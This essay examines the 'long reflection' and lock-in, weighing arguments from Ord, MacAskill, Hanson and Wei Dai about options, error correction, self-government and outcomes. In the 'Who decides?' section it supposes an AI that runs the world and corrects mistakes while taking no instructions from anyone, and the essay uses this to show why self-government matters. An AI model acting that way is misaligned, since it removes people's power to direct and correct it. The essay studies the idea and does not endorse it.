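A single score can also hide the weakest step. In the earlier example, fear stopped nearly all reporting, so the society corrected fewer than 4 mistakes in 100, even though its average success rate across the four steps was 69%. A country that succeeds 60% of the time at every step has a lower average but corrects about 13 in 100. Anyone using these indices to judge error correction should look first at a country's lowest rating.

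Holm would score near the top of both indices, but a researcher would have to look at the flooded valley and the island's debts to find out how little the islanders can still decide.

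## Does a long reflection keep error correction working?

Holm's people argue well about their dam, but they began arguing only after they had built it. The long reflection would put the argument before the irreversible decisions, which keeps options open by design. But it would correct mistakes only if people kept finding them and acting on what they found throughout the reflection.

### Aristotle and the case for waiting

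*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill argues for delay. His main example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and was ahead of his time on many questions, yet defended slavery because he believed that some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. MacAskill infers that we probably hold views just as bad without knowing it. If we built a permanent civilisation on those views, a good argument against them would come too late. He compares the wait to thinking about a career before choosing one, which a person should do for at least a few minutes. Spending 10,000 years on reflection in a civilisation that lasts a billion years would be like spending about seven hours of an 80-year life.

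Ord hopes the reflection would end with a final answer about which future is best. In a passage of *The Precipice* quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), he accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, and says people should then look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In other passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord says people could act before the reflection ends, as long as they are confident enough about the broad shape of their aim before each bold and possibly irreversible step. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue, he says, much as they did during the Renaissance. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that even without complete certainty or consensus, humanity could at least work out how much of either is enough.

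Postponement helps with the last step of error correction, because an alternative is still available when people reach a verdict. Aristotle's case shows how little it may do for the earlier steps. In the *Politics*, he reports that some people thought slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust, but he rejects their view. More than 2,000 years then passed before most countries abolished slavery, although any of them could have done so sooner. More than the arguments changed in that time. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that ended slavery there, four decades before Parliament voted to abolish it in most British colonies.

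### A pause that might never end

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that irreversible change is too ordinary to postpone. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to broad, deep changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Governments can try to control a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics. To prevent gradual change for centuries, they would have to coordinate far more closely and intrude much further into daily life. Hanson thinks a body able to do this would amount to a world government.

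Hanson also fears that people living through the pause would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the pause might continue forever. Humanity would then resemble Veld: it would have many options, but nobody could get its institutions to use them. Hanson does accept that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

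Ord calls this an attack on a straw man. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Wei Dai, 2026), he says neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection ended. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading humanity through the galaxy. People could take such a step once they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version.

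Ord's reply removes most of the need to supervise daily life, but it does not deal with gradual change. A body that screened for radical steps would probably have allowed motor cars, and so would the royal commission that worried about dust. If a pause allows such changes, some options will be lost without anyone deciding to give them up. Preventing them would require the powerful regulator Hanson fears. Defenders would do better to accept the loss and claim only that the pause protects the few choices that would settle nearly everything else.

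Scientists have paused research in the limited way that Hanson accepts. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the risk. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as research revealed less danger than many had feared. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, and biologists continued their other work. It was also unusually easy to keep, since few laboratories could do the experiments and many of them depended on public grants.

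Hanson's Overcoming Bias review of *What We Owe the Future* describes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid any departure from its own values, or many groups could compete until the most successful values became the most common. MacAskill wants to limit competition to prevent the second outcome, but Hanson guesses that a power able to do this would make values converge much faster than competition would. He suspects that many people favour such limits because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose, though he says MacAskill is less sure of himself.

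Competition favours groups that grow and win wars, so it does not correct moral errors by itself. MacAskill points out that faster growth or higher fertility does not make a society morally better. But people can see from a rival society that a different way of living works, which is hard to learn from a debate at home. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. He concedes that more deliberation would probably do no harm, but if he is right, people should expect less from it than MacAskill does.

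### Thinking without feedback

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) deliberately considers a harsh version of the pause, in which people also hold back economic growth. Ideas spread partly because they help people deal with the world, and partly because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or help a group demand resources. Hunger, war and trade penalise groups whose beliefs are badly wrong. Without those pressures, the other reasons for believing things would matter more. In an economy that could not grow, one person's gain would be another's loss, so people would have more reason to start from the conclusion that they deserve a larger share and then make moral arguments for it.

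Larks mentions Japan, which severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s, and believes this isolation produced no great advance. An episode from 1771 is better evidence than this broad judgment. The physician Sugita Genpaku and some colleagues watched the dissection of an executed criminal with a Dutch anatomy book in hand. The book's pictures matched the body, but the Chinese-based accounts they had learned did not. They published a translation of the book three years later. They needed both a body and a foreign book to discover the mistake, and the book had reached them because the government still admitted Dutch traders at Nagasaki.

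Larks considers the objection that competition and practical challenges teach people nothing about ethics, since nobody can check a moral view by dissection. One answer is that some moral questions depend partly on facts, such as what people do when they are free to choose. Another is that practical work teaches people to follow an argument and to give up ideas that fail. A comment on Wei Dai's post gives an example of how experience can also correct a person's values. A student is sure she wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud, but after more than ten years of training, she finds in her first month of work that she hates it. She might never have learned this by thinking longer beforehand. The commenter concludes that societies facing unfamiliar moral questions should move forward a little, see what happens and deliberate again.

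This is dependent learning applied to values. If people can evaluate a way of life only by living it, a pause that forbids them to try it keeps the option open but teaches them nothing about it. Even when they try it, the results may be hard to interpret. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* contrasts a mission to Mars, which is extremely difficult but gives clear feedback, with reforming a whole health-care system, where feedback is unclear. It adds that accurate feedback achieves nothing if the people who receive it have no incentive to respond. Both problems would be worse for a civilisation trying to judge its own values.

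For the long reflection, MacAskill favours a variety of cultures and fairly free migration, because people who move from one society to another provide some evidence that the second is better for them. Larks raises two difficulties. A society might be pleasant because it lives off others, for example by having no children and attracting adults whom another society has raised. And under MacAskill's limit on any one country's population, migration would no longer show where people wanted to live once the most attractive country was full. Counting applications would partly solve the second problem, but it would show only what potential migrants prefer, not how a society treats those who cannot apply to leave, such as its animals.

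### The decisions that come before safety

The long reflection is supposed to begin after humanity has become safe. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker objects that people could not become safe without first making many of the decisions they were supposed to reflect on. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, for instance, they might need a world government or a single dominant power. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their intelligence before the reflection, but whether to do that is one of the main questions they would have to answer during it. Stocker also asks why some 500 generations would give up benefits for descendants more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Living much longer might give them a reason, but that would be another momentous change.

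Maintaining the pause could require further decisions of this kind. Whoever reached the stars first might gain an enormous advantage, and groups would be less willing to wait if they feared that another would leave first. If 200 groups could each break the pause, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in any century, the pause would have an 82% chance of lasting one century and a 14% chance of lasting ten. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back.

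The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection states the objection more generally. If people constantly have to trade off reducing risk against keeping options open, it may make no sense to treat safety and reflection as successive stages.

Ord still thinks the order is roughly right. In his comments on Wei Dai's post, he says that people should deal with the current dangers and build good defences before they reflect, though he admits that removing every danger first is a simplification. Asked about people who might act on their own, MichaelA says that humanity would already need good ways of stopping them just to survive until the reflection. That is probably true, but it supports Stocker's point, since adopting them would be among the largest political decisions ever made.

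A better reply is that a large decision need not be irreversible. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, greatly reduced their nuclear arsenals from the late 1980s onwards, partly through treaties and without a world government. But reversible safety measures are also easier to lose. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Ord suggests a middle course, in which the commitment to avoid catastrophe would be very difficult to overturn, like a constitution, but not strictly permanent. That reduces the problem Stocker describes but introduces the difficulties of entrenched institutions.

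Stocker considers whether a powerful computer could avoid the race by finishing the reflection in a few days, and answers that people might make their worst mistakes while building the computer. MacAskill also thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

People who had reached safety through terrible acts might also be poor judges of those acts. Stocker imagines humanity reaching safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, and asks whether its philosophers would then admit that those systems had mattered. Those philosophers could be as loyal to the foundations of their society as Aristotle was to his.

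### Wei Dai's long self-correction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, agrees that humanity should not take such steps soon, but thinks the phrase "long reflection" wrongly implies that the reason is mainly a lack of time to think. In a July 2026 post, he argued that people are too flawed to use the time well, even with AI systems that sincerely helped them think. He proposed calling the slow process of fixing those flaws the "Long Self-Correction", and warned that it might fail.

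He thinks that every major moral theory has serious problems, and that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. His examples include FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In his view, both tried to do as much good as possible while assuming a competence they lacked. He adds that people compete for status but rarely discuss it, and that flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them.

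If he is right, the main danger during a long reflection is that people judge badly and then act on their judgement. In the earlier example, a society that always obeyed an inquiry that was no better than a coin toss did worse than one that ignored it.

Some commenters dispute the diagnosis. One thinks FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than philosophical overconfidence, and suspects that competition for status motivates much of the work that holds society together. The same commenter thinks what society really lacks is large-scale coordination. These are fair objections to parts of Wei Dai's list, but better coordination would also help people carry out a mistaken verdict.

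He is hopeful because people have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions in which they did so and give nobody the power to derail that progress permanently. Ord replied that this is almost exactly what he means by the long reflection. Ord would continue the messy process of improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and is wary of giving it a formal structure that might trap it.

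Yet nobody knows which conditions to preserve. One commenter thinks moral progress came largely from technology, which made slavery less useful to the rich and exposed public figures to more scrutiny. The commenter also thinks most of the improvement is only apparent, since people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. If new technology did drive moral progress, a pause that held back much technology might remove the cause. Another commenter attributes progress to a network of people who have different blind spots and can point out each other's errors. This commenter worries that a few AI systems, each writing an enormous amount, could come to dominate the network. If this view is right, preserving the conditions for progress means protecting the variety of critics.

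Wei Dai and Ord still disagree about whether security or correction comes first. Wei Dai expects humanity to become secure only when the correction is largely finished, because early on people might drift towards a bad outcome they could not leave, or stop correcting too soon out of shared overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Some do, but others develop quickly. For example, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act less than eight weeks after Hitler became chancellor.

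### How long should the wait last?

Ord thinks the process should ideally take thousands of years. The earlier example can show what such a wait would require. Suppose the inquiry becomes more accurate the longer it continues, but each century carries a fixed chance that the society permanently loses its ability to act on a warning. The delay still subtracts 5 whatever its length, and committing at once is still worth 10.

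| Length of the wait | Signal accuracy (q) | Value if the chance of losing the ability to respond is 1% a century | Value if it is 10% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.65 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| 500 years | 0.8 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 years | 0.9 | 33.0 | 15.8 |
| 2,000 years | 0.95 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 years | 1 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

At a risk of 10% a century, the best of these waits is 500 years, and waiting 2,000 years is worse than committing at once, even though people would know much more by then. The 10,000-year wait MacAskill described is the best in the table only if the risk is below about 0.15% a century. These figures are invented, and a society that could recover its ability to respond would have more reason to wait. But the figures do show that a longer reflection needs sturdier institutions, and few institutions have lasted even 1,000 years.

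One comment on Wei Dai's post proposes a less demanding aim, which is to keep errors small and slow enough for societies to survive them. Societies learn by trial and error, so the necessary correction should then happen by default, without any great improvement in human nature. This is close to Popper's view. Trial and error works best for mistakes that hurt the people who make them, and much less well for cruelty to a powerless group.

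### When many problems arrive at once

Trial and error also takes time, which is one reason to take seriously MacAskill's doubts about Popper's method when many huge problems arrive at once. His example in the Forethought essay *Viatopia* is the choice between accelerating AI to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, and slowing down to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He thinks people need some idea of the condition they want society to reach to make this choice.

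A follower of Popper could answer that "piecemeal" describes the size of each step and whether people can check its results, so a society may still work on many problems at once. A hundred cities can each try a different reform, as long as the reforms do not obscure each other's effects. Popper also ranked problems. He wanted governments to relieve the worst avoidable suffering before they tried to make people happier, a view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as *negative utilitarianism*. Deutsch's rule adds that people should give special priority to anything that threatens their means of correcting mistakes.

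Slowing down can also be a piecemeal measure, one that requires no picture of an ideal society. Suppose ten serious problems arise each year and a country's institutions can deal with six. The backlog then grows by four a year, whatever order the government tackles them in. The government could write down what it expects to happen if it slows one source of new problems, slow that source for two years, and compare the results with its prediction.

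MacAskill's argument still has some force against this answer. Popper told reformers to start from concrete evils. A patient who needs a cure today is much more concrete than a catastrophe that may never come, so Popper's method could favour speed for a poor reason. And if AI changed everything within a few years, people could not tell which reform had caused which result, even if every reform was small. But MacAskill's list of aims includes both material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, so it doesn't decide between speed and caution either. Popper's method has one practical advantage, because people will find out within a few years if a two-year slowdown fails, while a mistake about the direction of a whole civilisation may stay hidden for centuries.

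### A pause that could correct mistakes

Suppose twelve countries share a large lake. Some want to drain it for farmland, which would be irreversible, but all agree to wait. Their treaty should forbid only draining the lake, so that farming, invention and trade can still produce surprises. It should also say how the wait can end. In Gladish's *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving*, the philosopher Bryan Magee describes Popper as wanting criticism to be followed by "the genuine possibility of change". If draining required all twelve countries to agree, one could block it forever, however good the arguments became. If the ban expired, a bare majority could drain the lake during a brief spell of enthusiasm. Requiring two votes ten years apart, with at least eight countries in favour each time, would avoid both problems.

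The countries should keep their different ways of life and allow reversible trials. For example, one country might write down what it expects to happen to the fish and the soil, then keep water out of a single bay for five years while scientists from a country that opposes draining measure the results. People who would lose by draining, such as fishing families without a vote, should be able to address the council directly. The patrol that guards the lake will need enough force to stop any one country, so it should have no authority over newspapers, schools or borders, and countries on both sides of the argument should control its budget.

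The council also needs to know how far to trust its own judgement. It could publish forecasts that can be checked within a few years, such as the size of next year's catch, and keep a public record of how often it was right. A good record would not prove that its members were wise about values, but a bad one would be a warning about their judgement. Finally, every ten years someone outside the council should list the decisions that criticism has changed. If the list is still empty after fifty years, the countries should find out why before anyone votes on the lake.

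## Which of the two do arguments against lock-in protect?

Suppose the lake council's list of changed decisions stays empty for a thousand years. The lake is still full, so the twelve countries have kept their most important option, but criticism has never changed what they do. Writers who warn against lock-in define it in several ways, and whether this case counts depends on the definition.

### What would we lose?

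Ord is concerned with humanity's *potential*, meaning everything it could still achieve. In *The Precipice*, he describes losing it as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen through human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. In a 2019 talk about the book, he described one such dystopia, a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime determined to perpetuate itself rules everyone, leaving only a narrow range of terrible futures and no way out. Ord also worries about futures that their inhabitants want, such as one in which people never recognise some serious injustice. His examples therefore include failures of error correction, although the word "potential" suggests a concern with keeping options open.

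Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* quotes another of Ord's formulations, in which lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't use it because it requires specifying who has the option of changing what, which is often hard, for instance when somebody has created beings who dislike certain changes. They instead count an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and can predict everything except things like the weather.

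MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* he prefers the title's term, which means that an event could easily have turned out differently, that its effects last for a meaningful share of civilisation's remaining time, and that they change how good we should expect the future to be. He rejects definitions that require escape to be impossible because they exclude cases where powerful people could change society but won't, which he considers one of the central dangers. He is also dissatisfied with defining lock-in as a state that persists, because a loose reading of "persist" covers too much and a strict one leaves out a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

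*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper published by Forethought, nevertheless uses a definition of that kind. Lock-in happens when civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or enters the state's *basin of attraction*, the range of conditions from which it would drift into that state.

### Four worlds

Four imaginary worlds show how the definitions differ. Each lasts a million years.

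In the debating world, people argue freely for centuries about whether it is wrong to keep animals in cages, and nearly everyone concludes that it is. They would change their minds if somebody found a good objection, but nobody finds one.

In the ruler's world, one man holds all the power. He could change any law tomorrow, but he will never listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

In the world of closed communities, a thousand groups each live by a different creed. Members are free to leave or change their group's rules, but they never do because they were raised to dismiss all criticism.

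In the world with a fixed clause, machines enforce a constitution that gives every region one vote in a world council, whatever its population. People criticise the clause every year, but nobody can amend it. They settle everything else by free debate.

| Definition or test | Debating world | Ruler's world | Closed communities | Fixed clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change is almost impossible | No | For his subjects, but not for him | No | Yes |
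| Humanity loses its potential | No | Yes, if his world is bad enough | Only if most of them live badly | Only if it rules out most good futures |
| Uncertainty falls sharply | Yes, if people might have reached another view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An avoidable event has lasting effects on value | Yes, if people might have reached another view | Yes | Yes, if the creeds affect how good life is | Yes, if the clause does |
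| Society is very unlikely ever to leave its state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Somebody loses an option* | No | His subjects do | No | Yes |
| *Mistakes become harder to notice or fix* | No | Yes | Yes | Harder to fix |

The second-to-last row gives the standard of people who want to protect options, and the last row gives the standard of people who want to protect error correction. Only the last row matches the view that the debating world is the only one with nothing wrong with it.

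Closed communities might seem the least alarming of the four because many ways of life survive. MacAskill thinks settling space could produce something similar. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, each group could keep its territory indefinitely, and the final distribution of ways of life would depend heavily on who arrived first. This would fit Finnveden and colleagues' general definition of lock-in, because an observer could predict each territory's values. But powerful groups would still hold many different values, so it might not be what they call *global value lock-in*, in which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than was once possible.

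Under the definition based on uncertainty, successful inquiry can be lock-in. Suppose the imaginary observer has seen half of all civilisations like the debating world come to condemn cages, and those that do almost never change their minds. Uncertainty then falls sharply when the debate ends. If nearly all of them had come to condemn cages, there would have been little uncertainty to begin with, and the same debate would not be lock-in. Whether a moral discovery counts as lock-in therefore depends on how easily people could have missed it.

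Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. The definition also doesn't imply that lock-in is bad, and they suggest that it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century. That fall isn't necessarily bad either, since variance would fall just as much if a wonderful future became certain as if a terrible one did.

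An argument against lock-in therefore needs a further premise about what makes some lock-ins bad. Suppose two societies each have about a 1% chance of ever changing their views on cages. In the first, there is a 1% chance that a good objection exists, and people would accept it 95% of the time (0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 1%). In the second, there is a 50% chance that a good objection exists, but people would accept it only 2% of the time (0.5 × 0.02 = 1%). Predicting only whether each society will change would not distinguish them, even though the first is stable because it is probably right and the second because its people would almost certainly reject a good objection.

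### MacAskill's lists

MacAskill's own proposals mix the two aims. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, he borrows the idea of *primary goods* from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose term covers things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. These mostly increase what a society can do, and a rich and peaceful dictatorship could have all of them.

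He adds five conditions that would help a society steer itself.

| Condition for viatopia | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| A wide variety of futures stays possible | Options |
| People are able and motivated to reflect on their values | Noticing mistakes |
| Better arguments win out in collective deliberation | Judging criticism |
| Decision processes help people realise what they value | Changing decisions |
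| Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements | The arrangements themselves, including any faults they have |

Only the first condition is about options themselves. The second includes the word "motivated" because the ruler who never listens is able to reflect but isn't motivated to. The last condition raises the lock-in paradox again.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* separates keeping options open from steering, but this division doesn't match the one between options and error correction. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include preventing autocracy, delaying the settlement of space, giving new laws an expiry date, and slowing the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Delaying settlement is the clearest case of protecting options. He wants to slow the intelligence explosion partly to give institutions time to understand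 what is happening and respond, which helps error correction. An expiry date serves both purposes because it reopens a choice and requires someone to review it. Preventing autocracy is also partly about error correction, because a dictator can avoid criticism even if he leaves every future open.

His proposals for steering also include error correction. He wants better ways to make collective decisions, and observes that institutions rarely adopt better voting methods because a new method changes who has power. Many experts have noticed this error, but the people who could correct it have reasons not to.

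### Is it the options themselves?

The best argument for protecting options is that doing so requires little trust. People who disagree about what is good, and about which institutions should judge it, can still agree not to destroy anything they might later need. When courts and newspapers fail, a country that still has its land, money and freedom of action may be able to rebuild them, but no court can restore Holm's valley.

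This neutrality is hard to keep once somebody asks which options matter. A comment on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a discussion of definitions, considers the researcher Daniel Dewey's suggestion that existential risk is a reduction in the number of available options. The commenter suspects that any objective count would end up measuring physical quantities, such as how many particles people control, how many ways they could arrange them and how much energy they have. By that count, a tyrant who conquered a galaxy would have far more options than a free people on one planet.

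Some possible futures are terrible. If humanity made it impossible for anyone to torture a billion people, it would have fewer options, but few people would call that a loss. We could count only good futures, but then somebody would have to decide which futures are good, and the argument for keeping options open would no longer work without trusting someone's judgement.

Keeping a good future possible does not make it likely. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post about Ord's definitions, raises the question of what to say if humanity keeps its potential but doesn't use it well. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the best future humanity can reach is worth 1,000, every other future is worth nothing, and the chance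 of reaching the best one is 50%. Then a ruler takes over who could still choose that future but has only a 1% chance of doing so. The expected value falls from 500 to 10, but potential, if measured by the best future still possible, stays at 1,000.

### Error correction and its limits

MacAskill gives one of the best arguments for protecting error correction when discussing the values of AI systems, and the same reasoning applies to societies. He thinks it would be easier to give an AI a good enough method for improving its moral views than to give it good enough views. An AI with a somewhat flawed method may correct the method and eventually reach the right view, but one with somewhat wrong views is more likely to keep them.

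Suppose one society holds 10 mistaken moral views and never revises any of them. Another starts with 100, but in each generation its critics correct a tenth of those that remain. By the 22nd generation it has fewer mistakes than the first society, and by the 44th it has fewer than one on average. But if people also introduce 2 new mistakes in each generation, the second society's total settles at 20, and the first society always has fewer. Protecting error correction is therefore a good policy only if critics remove mistakes faster than reformers, rulers and fashions add them.

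The table's bottom row gives another reason to think correction is what matters. Whether errors can be corrected explains why a settled opinion can be harmless in the debating world and harmful among the closed communities, even though both have kept all their options. This argument will seem weaker to someone who disagrees about the communities, perhaps because they find a thousand ways of life valuable whatever their members think of criticism.

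One could answer that arguments against lock-in protect options and error correction equally, since the two were complements in the earlier worked example. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways in which future decision-makers who knew that moral arguments would change their minds could prevent this. They could destroy options by irrevocably committing their resources to their present aims, or destroy error correction by controlling their information so that they never heard the arguments. Both would have the same result, so guarding against only one would leave the other available.

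This is a good reason to protect both, though much of the value of options depends on learning. Options are also valuable because they serve people who want different things, as with Holm's goats and vegetables, and error correction can't explain that part of their value.

### Who decides?

Jefferson's claim that no generation may bind the next applies to good laws as well as bad ones. On this view, lock-in deprives people of self-government, the power to decide how they will live together.

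This answer differs from the previous one when the overseer is infallible. Suppose an AI ran the world, noticed every mistake faster than any citizen could, and fixed it at once, but took no instructions from anyone. Someone who cared only about error correction would have no complaint, but someone who cared about self-government would object even if the AI never did anything the citizens would have voted against. The same objection applies to the fixed clause, because even if one vote per region were perfectly fair, the people living under the clause would have no say in whether to keep it.

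MacAskill complains that most existing voting methods represent the will of the people poorly and do little to help the best arguments win. In the common system where each voter picks one candidate and the one with the most votes wins, a ballot contains almost no information about what the voter thinks of the other candidates. In *approval voting*, which he considers far better, voters may mark every candidate they find acceptable. Ballots would then record more about what voters want, but the method would not by itself give voters better reasons for wanting it. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens who hear witnesses before deciding could improve the reasoning, but most people would have no vote on the matter.

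Self-government doesn't fully account for lock-in either. The members of the closed communities may govern themselves and still never correct a mistake. Citizens whom a ruler has designed to approve of him would freely vote for him every time. And a free people might vote for a law that can never be amended. A rule of respecting each generation's choices would then support both the people who passed the law and their grandchildren who object to it.

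### Would it be a loss to lock in good values?

A fifth answer is that only the final outcome matters. On this view, options, criticism and elections are useful only if they lead to a better future, and nothing valuable would be lost if people could permanently lock in good values.

*Beyond Existential Risk* develops this approach by arguing against *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rule says that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. The paper's counterexample is a strong world government formed to stop terrorists from using biological weapons. It would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its more authoritarian and less diverse society would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

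The paper splits an action's effect on expected value into two parts:

effect = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without the action and with it, and K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding average values of the future if people avoid it. If extinction is worth 0, and the world government raises the chance of avoiding it from 0.99 to 1 but lowers the value of the future from 100 to 95, then preventing extinction adds 1 ((1 − 0.99) × 100) and the worse future subtracts 5 (1 × (95 − 100)). The net effect is −4, even though the government is the right choice under Maxipok. The paper concludes that people should avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that occur. On this view, delay is useful when it leads to better decisions but has no value of its own.

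The outcome answer also leads to a different verdict on human extinction, which ends all of humanity's options whatever happens next. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses at a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth, provided most other mammals survived, and about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly 50%, the chance of somebody replacing humanity would be 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). If the replacements were as good as we are, extinction would destroy only a quarter of the expected long-term value. These are rough guesses about events nobody has observed, but they show that a loss of human options and a loss of value can be very different in size.

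The difficulty with this answer is deciding who gets to lock in their values. MacAskill observes that leaving one's values unprotected can seem reckless, since few people would want to risk a later fascist takeover. But a fascist could use the same reasoning to protect his regime from liberal democracy. If everyone accepted the argument, whoever first had the power to lock in their values would determine the future, whether or not they were right.

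Suppose a generation is 90% sure of its values and expects that an open society would end up with the right values 70% of the time. By its own estimate, it should lock in its values now. But if generations that felt equally sure had been right only 10% of the time, keeping society open would be much better. MacAskill's history of failed utopias suggests a large gap between confidence and accuracy, though it gives no figure. People who care only about outcomes therefore usually have a strong reason to protect error correction, as long as they admit they may be wrong.

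The two answers still conflict in an emergency. If an open society had only a 5% chance of ending up with the right values, perhaps because a tyrant was about to conquer it, locking in values with a 10% chance of being right would produce a better outcome on average. Someone committed to error correction might accept locking in a few basic protections, but would want to know how the generation making the choice had arrived at 5%, since exaggerating the danger is an easy way to justify permanent power.

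### What is a mistake if there is no moral truth?

The case for error correction assumes that people can be mistaken about values as well as facts. *Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. *Anti-realists* deny this. If they are right, it is less clear what a society would be correcting.

An anti-realist can still call something a mistake if the people concerned could come to recognise it as a failure by their own standards. Aristotle defended slavery partly on the basis of false beliefs about what slaves were capable of. People may also hold conflicting values, or want something that they would stop wanting if they knew what it was like, as with the student who hated working as a doctor. Free criticism would help people recognise these mistakes.

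A harder case is a cruel ruler who knows all the facts, never contradicts himself, and would still be cruel after any amount of reflection. If there is no moral truth, he has made no mistake. His subjects could still object that he rules without their consent, or that his world is terrible by their values. The first objection is about self-government and the second about outcomes, so anti-realists have to rely more on those two answers. If people elsewhere had reflected as carefully as those in the debating world and decided to keep the cages, anti-realists would say that neither society was in error, although the animals would be much worse off where the cages remained.

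If moral truths exist, critics would have more to discover, but that would not ensure that anyone listened to them. In defending his rule, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity capturing any object that comes close enough, but questions whether morality attracts civilisations so reliably. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or he might choose never to learn it because he expected the knowledge to change his aims.

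The paper also discusses a more hopeful argument. People's selfish wants may be easier to satisfy than their wish to do good, so as they become richer, they may spend a larger share of their money on doing good. Suppose spending x on herself gives someone a satisfaction of 20√x, while each unit spent on doing good always gives her 1. She will spend 100 on herself and the rest on doing good. With a fortune of 200, half goes to good causes, and with 10,000, 99% does. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible. Wealth also might not make people's moral views more accurate, so a rich civilisation that is wrong about what is good might spend nearly everything on temples to a favoured god.

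Inquiry would matter most if moral realism were true and careful thinkers tended to reach the same conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that institutions which pursued philosophy ambitiously would end up behaving very similarly, whatever their original values. Only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could then keep the values they started with. In that case, a ban on inquiry might do more to settle the future than any particular moral belief.

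Someone unsure whether moral truth exists has good reason to protect criticism, since it would help in either case. They also have reason to protect self-government, because without moral truth some disagreements involve no error. If Holm's families voted to plant vegetables in their only field, no critic could show that the outvoted families were mistaken to want goats, so those families would need another vote.
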